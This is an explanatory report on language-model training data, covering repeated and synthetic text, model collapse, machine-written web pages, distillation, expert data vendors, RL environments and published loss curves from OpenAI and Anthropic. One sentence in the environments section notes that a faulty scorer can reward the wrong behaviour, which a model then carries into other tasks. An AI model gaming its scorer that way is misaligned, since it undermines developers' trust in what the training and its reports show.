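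Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to fit accidental details of its text. The best value for the largest models in this experiment was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this change, larger models kept improving. The fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

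Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text, in different random orders and from different starting parameters, and averaged their predictions. The members of such a group, called an ensemble, may pick up different patterns, so together they can do better than one large model. The researchers estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss.

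That figure is an extrapolation, but the researchers also trained an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. Running five models takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight smaller models. This model kept 83% of the eight-model ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size.

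Lovelace and colleagues confirmed that stronger weight decay helps when text is scarce. Raising it to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, but the same setting made models worse when they saw all their text only once. For a corpus of 250 million tokens, the stronger setting became better above about 3 × 10^18 operations.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* adds a method in which the model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and predicts the next token both times. This makes it rely less on exact wording. When added to strong weight decay, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The same experiments suggest that weak weight decay had exaggerated the advantage of diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. Trained on 100 million tokens with weak weight decay, a diffusion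 model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, although the two kinds of loss are not exactly comparable.

The paper also replaces Chinchilla's formula with

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

where ρ controls how sharply the limit on a model's performance shifts from its size to its text. Unlike Chinchilla's formula, this one allows extra text to help large models more, as it did in the experiments. After fitting both formulas to runs with up to 300 million different tokens, the researchers predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

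All these savings in text take extra compute. If each model in the five-model ensemble trained for 16 epochs, as the paper's settings imply, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, nearly 50 times as many as the best standard model. Each model in the ensemble also had seven parameters for every token in the corpus. At that ratio, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need five models with 105 trillion parameters each, far beyond what anyone can train now. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the savings will continue at larger scales, but a developer with trillions of tokens would at first have enough compute for only part of them.

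### A hard limit or a rising cost

The evidence suggests that general text will become more expensive for developers, at least for the rest of this decade. They can repeat their best text about four times with little loss, accept lower-quality pages, buy access to more text, or use more compute per token, but each option costs more the further they take it.

After 300 trillion tokens, more text of the same kind may add little. In Chinchilla's formula, even unlimited text would then reduce the loss by only another 0.01 to 0.04, depending on whose constants are used. This estimate extrapolates to 600 times as many tokens as any run behind the formula, and a model could still learn many useful rare facts with only a small change in average loss. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep improving models by making them larger while keeping the text fixed, with gains equivalent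 to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

None of these measures would sustain the old growth in data for long. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, even a fivefold saving in text lasts less than two years. Paying people to write more would not keep up either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They still expect synthetic data and more efficient learning to keep progress going. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%.

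The limit is much stricter for subjects and languages with little text, because repeating text can't add facts that it lacks. For a language with only a few billion tokens online, training for ten epochs and using an ensemble would still give a developer the equivalent of far less text than the trillions of tokens available in English.

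## Data made by models, experts and practice tasks

Besides collecting existing text and training on it more than once, developers make or buy new data. They have models rewrite web pages or write new documents, pay experts to answer questions and demonstrate their work, and build training environments, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

### Rewriting pages and writing from scratch

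Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. In rephrasing, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same information in another form. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity in 2019, when solar power supplied nearly one-fifth of about 285 terawatt-hours. The new version changes "nearly one-fifth" to "close to 20%" and keeps the state, year and amount the same. Other prompts turn a page into questions and answers, a table or a tutorial.

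A model can also write text from scratch, given only a topic, but the result then depends on what the model already knows. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known, and Tramel puts the synthetic share of Phi-4's training text at about 40%. Someone has to list the topics, though, and it is hard to write a list long enough for trillions of tokens. Rephrasing doesn't need such a list, because its variety comes from the original web pages. Nemotron-CC, a corpus from Tramel's employer, Nvidia, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

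### Controlled comparisons

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text came from a model with 7 billion parameters, which rewrote Common Crawl pages as polished articles or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the same pages. They then measured the trained models' loss on human-written text from other sources.

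Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone, at least in longer runs. Rephrased text alone was no better than web pages alone, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks never did. The web pages were unfiltered, so ordinary quality filtering might have produced some of the same gain.

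*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports a similar speed-up. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of a mixture with 40% synthetic text to match the test scores of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus. That is 7.7 times faster, or about 5.8 times after adding Tramel's estimate of the compute for generating the text. DatologyAI rephrased carefully selected pages, so the speed-up reflects both selection and rewriting. The speed-up was 2.7-fold against Nvidia's synthetic text, which also came from selected pages. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so it has an interest in the result.

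Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared prompts while keeping the source pages and the training budget fixed. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The filtered web corpus DCLM gave 13.77, and most existing rephrasing prompts did no better. Four new prompts did:

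| Pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Part of the gain may come from practice with the tests' format. One version of the table data raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points, which by itself adds about 1.6 points to the average. The best data in the study raised the average by 3.4 points. Synthetic text lowered scores on tests of common sense, but adding web pages recovered much of the loss.

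The studies disagree about the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% was best for rephrased pages, but this figure is approximate because their detailed search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues found that scores peaked at 60% to 80%. A likely reason for the difference is that Kang's team measured loss on ordinary text, while Niklaus's team used tests, many of which resemble the rewritten pages.

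It is also unclear how the best share of synthetic text changes with model size. In Kang's experiments, larger models tolerated less of it, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion.

### Why rewriting helps

Rewriting text can pack more information into each token. In one *BeyondWeb* experiment, a model trained on web pages and plain summaries of those pages scored 46.7%, while one trained on the pages twice scored 45.5%. With Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts that a larger model wrote from scratch, the score was 47.1%.

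The variety of synthetic text also matters. Tramel cites a finding from work on the Chinese model Kimi K2 that training once on ten different rephrasings was at least as good as training ten times on one. Niklaus and colleagues found that the small model SmolLM2 produced better training text than Qwen3 models of the same size, although only 68% of its mathematics problems had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen3's. Qwen3's output was repetitive, with 7,619 of 10,000 samples beginning with the same word.

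This may be why large models are not better at rephrasing. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit above 1 billion parameters for most prompts. Small generators are also cheaper to run. Niklaus's team produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $29,000, or $60 per billion tokens. An earlier project that used a model with 70 billion parameters needed about 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens.

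Rewriting can also produce useful training data from pages that a quality filter would discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web corpus with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.82 to 12.99.

The generator may also add knowledge of its own. DatologyAI tested this by having a model continue web pages from their first half. Training on the real half-pages plus these continuations gave a score of 46.2%, the same as training on the complete pages. But the generator had learned from far more text than the experiment allowed, so it could supply facts that the half-pages lacked. Synthetic text therefore extends a limited corpus partly by adding information from the larger corpus used to train the generator.

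Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how far rephrasing can stretch a limited supply of real text. They started with 200 million tokens of web text and had a model rephrase each document up to 32 times. Adding the full set of rephrasings lowered loss on real web text as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. The average document had 1,243 tokens and the average rephrasing 708, so adding about 18 synthetic tokens for every real one helped about as much as adding half a real token. Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.64. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

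### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

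The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained without any of the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

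Rare cases vanish first because a finite sample can miss them. If a kind of document has probability q and the next dataset contains M documents, the chance that none of them is of this kind is

(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−qM)

A sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of missing something that occurs once in a million documents, but only about a 0.005% chance of missing something ten times as common. In the simplest version of the theory, each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its dataset, so anything one sample misses never returns. Cases keep disappearing by chance until every document is the same. Real models also add errors because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible parameters.

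The experiment was harsher than ordinary training. Each generation learned only from the one before it, apart from the 10% of original data kept in the milder version. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so probably made rare wording disappear sooner.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when old data stays in the training set. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on the TinyStories collection, had each model generate a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Loss rose with every generation when each new collection replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they added the new collection to all the earlier data.

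They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data generated by the previous one. The table shows roughly how the error grows, as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data in generation n | Growth of error | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data, always the same amount | n | 10 |
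| Only the newest synthetic data, but n times as much | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | at most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.5 |

With accumulation, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its random errors move the model only 1/n as far and add 1/n² as much to the squared error as the first batch did. Summed over any number of generations, these additions never exceed about 1.65 times the first batch's contribution. The other two sums grow without limit.

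Limiting the error does not prevent all harm. The image models in the study still got slowly worse with accumulated data, and their pictures lost details such as glasses. The language models were small, and the "real" stories in their training data were themselves machine-written. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues from theory that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that a small fixed share of human data may not be enough.

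The pretraining comparisons tested only one generation. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased pages, but text written from scratch produced some of the losses that the theory predicts. Rephrasing keeps rare subjects in the data because each document starts from a real page. A developer who keeps old crawls and labels synthetic text can avoid the worst case, but rare facts and styles could still become less common without much effect on the average loss.

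### Machine-written text on the web

Developers also collect synthetic text without meaning to. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), the Pew Research Center ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls by Common Crawl between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 crawl, about 10% of pages showed strong signs of machine writing. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was more than a third, according to The Next Web (2026). The overall share is lower because most pages on the web are older than ChatGPT.

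Commercial sites have more of this text. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) puts Pew's shares at 9.3% for .com pages, 4.6% for .org pages and around 1% for .edu and .gov pages. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes an earlier study of 65,000 web addresses by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that machine-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and then stayed about level. Graphite counted only articles and used a different detector, so its higher share doesn't contradict Pew's. Both are far below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report predicted for 2026.

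Detectors make mistakes, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) argues that researchers should treat their scores as noisy measurements. One standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and catches 90% of the machine-written ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, the true share of machine-written pages is about 10%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is only about 6%. Pew's pages from before ChatGPT provide a check on these false flags, because few of them can be machine-written. The flagged share began to climb only in late 2022.

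The age of web pages matters in pretraining. A developer who combines old and new crawls accumulates data much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did. But getting recent facts means relying on recent pages, a third of which may be machine-written. The developer usually doesn't know which model wrote those pages or whether anybody checked them.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. The student model learns to imitate the teacher's answers and often the reasoning behind them. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities through reinforcement learning. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates that many Chinese teams quickly reached 80% to 90% of leading models' performance through distillation. It also reports that some data companies use many accounts to collect reasoning from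 foreign models, then sell it as premium data.

Microsoft AI avoided training MAI-Thinking-1 on the outputs of other companies' models, a method called distillation. The team also left synthetic text out of pretraining and tried to remove machine-written pages from its 30 trillion tokens. Language models helped clean some pages, but only by choosing which passages to keep. The team accepts that distillation is faster, but thinks that abilities learned this way are harder to steer and less robust, and so a poor basis for long reinforcement learning. It also wants clean data that it can trust.

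MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so a developer can build a strong reasoning model without training it on answers from another company's models. The score doesn't show that such training, called distillation, would have made the model worse, because that would take a comparison between two otherwise identical models. The team did use self-distillation, in which a model learns from the output of the developer's own models.

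### Experts and recordings

Some knowledge, such as how an accountant builds a financial model or why a doctor rejects a diagnosis, is not on the web in a useful form. Developers pay experts to write answers, record each step of a task, or draw up marking schemes for a model's work. According to Huxiu's article, it takes 10,000 to 100,000 high-quality examples to improve a model noticeably in one field. This is far less data than a pretraining corpus contains, but each example can be expensive.

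Experts can also write rules that a program applies to many cases. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a project by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the data company Snorkel AI. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and refined the rules using 3,200 records labelled by experts. The resulting model identified a type of cancer with 93% accuracy.

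The companies that supply expert data have grown quickly. Huxiu cites a *Forbes* report that Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. Meta's 2025 investment valued Scale AI at more than $29 billion. Mercor raised money at a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025 and was reportedly discussing $20 billion in August 2026. Snorkel AI's valuation passed $3.5 billion in 2026. Valuations reflect investors' expectations, so they are a poor guide to current spending. Huxiu estimates that Chinese developers' core budget for advanced data is between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or at most about $280 million.

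A high price doesn't guarantee expert work. Huxiu describes an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming examples at 50 yuan each. The work passed through several layers of subcontractors to students, who received 1.5 to 3 yuan per example. The buyer checked only 3% to 5% of such orders, so suppliers prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. Large buyers now test whether a supplier's data helps by training models with and without it.

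Training robots requires recordings of movement, which web text can't provide. Mecka AI recruits people to wear motion sensors and film themselves with their phones while they make coffee or repair appliances. It turns the recordings into datasets for companies that build humanoid robots. The company was two years old when it raised $60 million in 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to the *Science and Technology Daily* article.

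### Training environments

Developers can use compute to generate training data by having a model attempt tasks in a training environment. For a programming task, the environment might contain a copy of some software with a known bug, tools for editing files and running commands, and tests that check whether the bug is fixed. The model reads the instructions, tries something, sees the result and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. The tests then score the attempt for reinforcement learning.

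A thousand tasks with 16 attempts each and 20,000 tokens per attempt produce 320 million tokens. The developer can run the same tasks again later and get different attempts, because the model has changed. Unlike a rephrased page, each attempt comes with evidence of whether it worked. Developers also check synthetic pretraining data this way. For example, a model can translate a program from Python to C++, and the developer can keep the translation only if it runs correctly.

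The supply of useful attempts still has limits. Many methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If a model attempts a task eight times, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 99% for a task it solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. With 64 attempts, the second figure rises to 47%. More compute can therefore help the model learn from hard tasks, but tasks it always solves stop being useful, and the developer has to find harder ones.

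An environment can be cheap to run compared with what it costs to build. Huxiu reports a price of around 10,000 yuan, or $1,400, for one recorded example of complex work with several tools. An environment also needs working software and a reliable scorer, but its builder can reuse much of the software for other tasks. Generating 20,000 tokens and training on them takes about 5.6 × 10^15 operations for a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token, as MAI-Thinking-1 does. At 10^14 operations a second and $2 an hour, that costs about three cents. Long tasks can take many times as many tokens, and the estimate leaves out the cost of the computers that run the environment's software.

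It is less certain how far the gains carry over to other tasks. Microsoft AI trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one. This suggests that practice in one area doesn't fully replace practice in another, although separate training is also easier to manage. High test scores can be misleading because, according to Huxiu, some suppliers sell reworded test questions as training data. Testing the model on tasks with different software and scoring is a better check.

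A model's earlier training also affects how much it gains from later training. Tramel cites an experiment in which two models with 8 billion parameters went through the same later training, but only one had reasoning examples in its pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, that model solved 32% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 13% for the other. Such examples are not essential, since MAI-Thinking-1 began reinforcement learning without any reasoning written by other models.

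Environments work best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and software. Legal advice and business plans need a human or another model to judge them, which costs more or leads to more mistakes. A faulty scorer rewards the wrong behaviour, and a model can carry what it learns this way into other tasks.

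## What data and loss curves tell forecasters

Forecasters of AI progress want to know how large training runs can become and how capable a model a run of a given size will produce. Data affects both because it limits the size of runs and accounts for part of the yearly gain in efficiency. Automated researchers might also learn to improve the data. The leading companies rarely publish the numbers needed to test such forecasts, but in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released the losses of their base models.

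### Data in a forecast

Forecasters who treat data as a ceiling project the compute of the largest training runs, work out how many tokens those runs would need, and compare that number with the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues used this method to forecast that datasets will reach the size of the stock around 2028. Their projection of compute now looks doubtful for at least one company. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far less.

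At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If developers can keep improving their models with runs of this size, the text will last longer than the forecast implies. Heavy overtraining would shorten that time, since a run with the same compute at 1,000 tokens per parameter would process about 130 trillion tokens.

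Forecasters often combine compute and efficiency into effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would need to get the same result. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. If compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 6.3-fold. The paper attributes most of the efficiency gain to data, with a 12.0-fold saving over six years. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency will keep improving at this rate is therefore largely assuming that data will keep improving.

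AI systems might speed up work on training data. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which leads to still more capable models. Data work suits automation in some ways, because a program can score each new filter by training a small model on the filtered data. But these tests need chips, which extra labour doesn't supply, and a filter that helps a small model may not help a large one.

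Davidson thinks extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The table lists some of these losses in order of model release. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale.

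| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is about 47%. Pachocki links these seemingly small changes to large differences in ability. According to Cornelißen's summary of his account in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further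 transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

This last prediction is hard to use because it doesn't specify which abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

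The loss fell less steadily in the earlier period than the line suggests. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra four years later, it fell by an average of 0.057 a year. The loss was 0.732 in November 2026, and the date when a forecaster would expect OpenAI to reach the range that Pachocki mentions depends heavily on which of these rates the forecaster uses.

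| Assumed fall per year | Months until 0.70 | Months until 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.057, the average since late 2022 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.022, the rate before February 2026 | 17 | 28 |

### Why the loss may have fallen faster

Steady growth in compute would not produce this curve. Under a scaling law, each fourfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above its floor, so the loss should fall by slightly less each year. Either the measurement is misleading, or OpenAI's compute or efficiency rose unusually fast.

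The philosopher Toby Ord questions the measurement. One of his objections is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so they would predict it better even if they had improved at nothing else. Patel and Han had a related problem because their models were trained on different datasets, so they compared test scores instead of loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That might distort comparisons with the oldest models, but a change in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026.

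Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested Ord's objection about code on models that anyone can download. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main results hardly depended on which he used. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because Ivanov compared models from many companies, and OpenAI's later models could still have gained an extra advantage on OpenAI's own code.

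Anthropic's losses offer a separate check. They come from different test text, so only the changes over time are comparable.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

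机器之心 describes this curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months to the unreleased model of November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate compares one model at release with another at an earlier stage, so it may overstate the change. METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but finds it less clear than OpenAI's and notes that OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat before. An industry-wide breakthrough would probably have changed both curves to a similar degree, so much of the cause of OpenAI's change probably lies in its own history or its test.

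gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers such a history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements together and then used its spare computing power for larger runs. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a large run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

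A rough calculation shows that this explanation is large enough. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, and with parameters and tokens in the best proportion, the loss above its floor E falls as effective compute to the power −0.178. OpenAI's loss was around 0.90 through most of 2025, so reaching 0.761 required effective compute to grow by a factor of

((0.90 − E) / (0.761 − E))^(1/0.178)

The required factor is about 4 if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, 11 if it is 0.5 and 33 if it is 0.6. Two missed years of growth, at fourfold a year in compute and 1.57-fold a year in efficiency, would come to a factor of about 40. Catching up could therefore explain the whole fall if the floor is 0.6 or lower, but not if it is 0.65, where the required factor is about 95. The calculation takes its exponent from web text and its efficiency gain from very small models, so it shows only that the explanation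 is plausible. Forecasters can test the explanation by checking whether the fall slows once OpenAI has caught up, as it should if the explanation is right.

Better data could contribute to a real improvement or to an artefact in the measured loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some gains to come from unglamorous work such as choosing how much code to include in the training data. More code might make a model better at programming, but the drop in its loss on a sample of code would overstate how much the model had improved overall.

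Automated research fits the dates less well. If Spud's pretraining took three to four months, its developers must have settled on most of its methods by late 2025, when AI agents were weaker. Agents may have contributed more to the later models. Evidence from capability scores is also ambiguous. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

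OpenAI and other developers could publish measurements that would separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Heavier training on code | Losses of the same models on prose, mathematics and other people's code |
| A small sample or a change of tokeniser | Margins of error, and loss per character instead of per token |
| More compute | Loss plotted against training compute, which Raschka asks for |
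| Better data or better model design | Small runs that combine old designs with new data and new designs with old data |
| Delayed research | The dates when each base model finished pretraining, and the rate of fall in 2027 |
| Automated research | Records of how much research AI did, and similar accelerations at other companies |

### How loss relates to ability

Loss is useful to forecasters if it predicts what a model can do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examines abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It reports that base models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. This held when the corpus, tokeniser and model design stayed the same, but companies change all of these between generations.

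Forecasters can also skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores directly from the training budget. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^k

Here C is training compute, and A and k are constants fitted for each test. At 50% accuracy, the left side of the equation equals 0.69. As compute grows, each halving of this value raises accuracy, first to 71%, then to 84% and then to 92%. This method predicted the scores of larger models better than the older method, which first predicts the loss and then converts it to a score. But like the loss, it describes pretraining.

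Reinforcement learning breaks the link between loss and the finished model's ability, as o3's lead over GPT-4o showed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Ivanov estimated how fast ability grows at a fixed loss by fitting a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress did not depend on a lower loss.

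This share may be too low for the leading companies. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 a year, with no change in loss. Ivanov's sample begins in January 2025 and contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. Companies may not find another jump of that size, but anyone who bases a forecast on his estimate is assuming that they won't.

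The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own Capability Index. Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's models are consistent with this. They rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed, and by about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141.

According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested in a METR note of 5 December why capability indexes could rise steadily even if base models began improving faster. Test scores also depend on how well a model uses many output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering, and this skill can improve while the base model's loss barely changes. The indexes let models produce as many tokens as they need, so they reflect both kinds of progress. OpenAI's gains may have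 come mainly from better use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026.

The three researchers present this explanation as a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. Some of OpenAI's findings are consistent with it. Pachocki says written-out reasoning does not lower the loss, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models can do more tasks without such reasoning as their loss falls. A good test would restrict models to short answers. If the explanation is right, scores should have changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and risen quickly in 2026.

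Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the arrival of reasoning models, but an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2 did not. That test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. Progress in using more attempts, tools and tokens may therefore raise scores on some tests but not others.

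### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the losses partly to support a proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour. Loss is useful here because it summarises broad ability in one number and remains informative once models can answer every question on a test. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an early warning about abilities that nobody has tested for.

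Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the sole basis for a limit. In his clearest example, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

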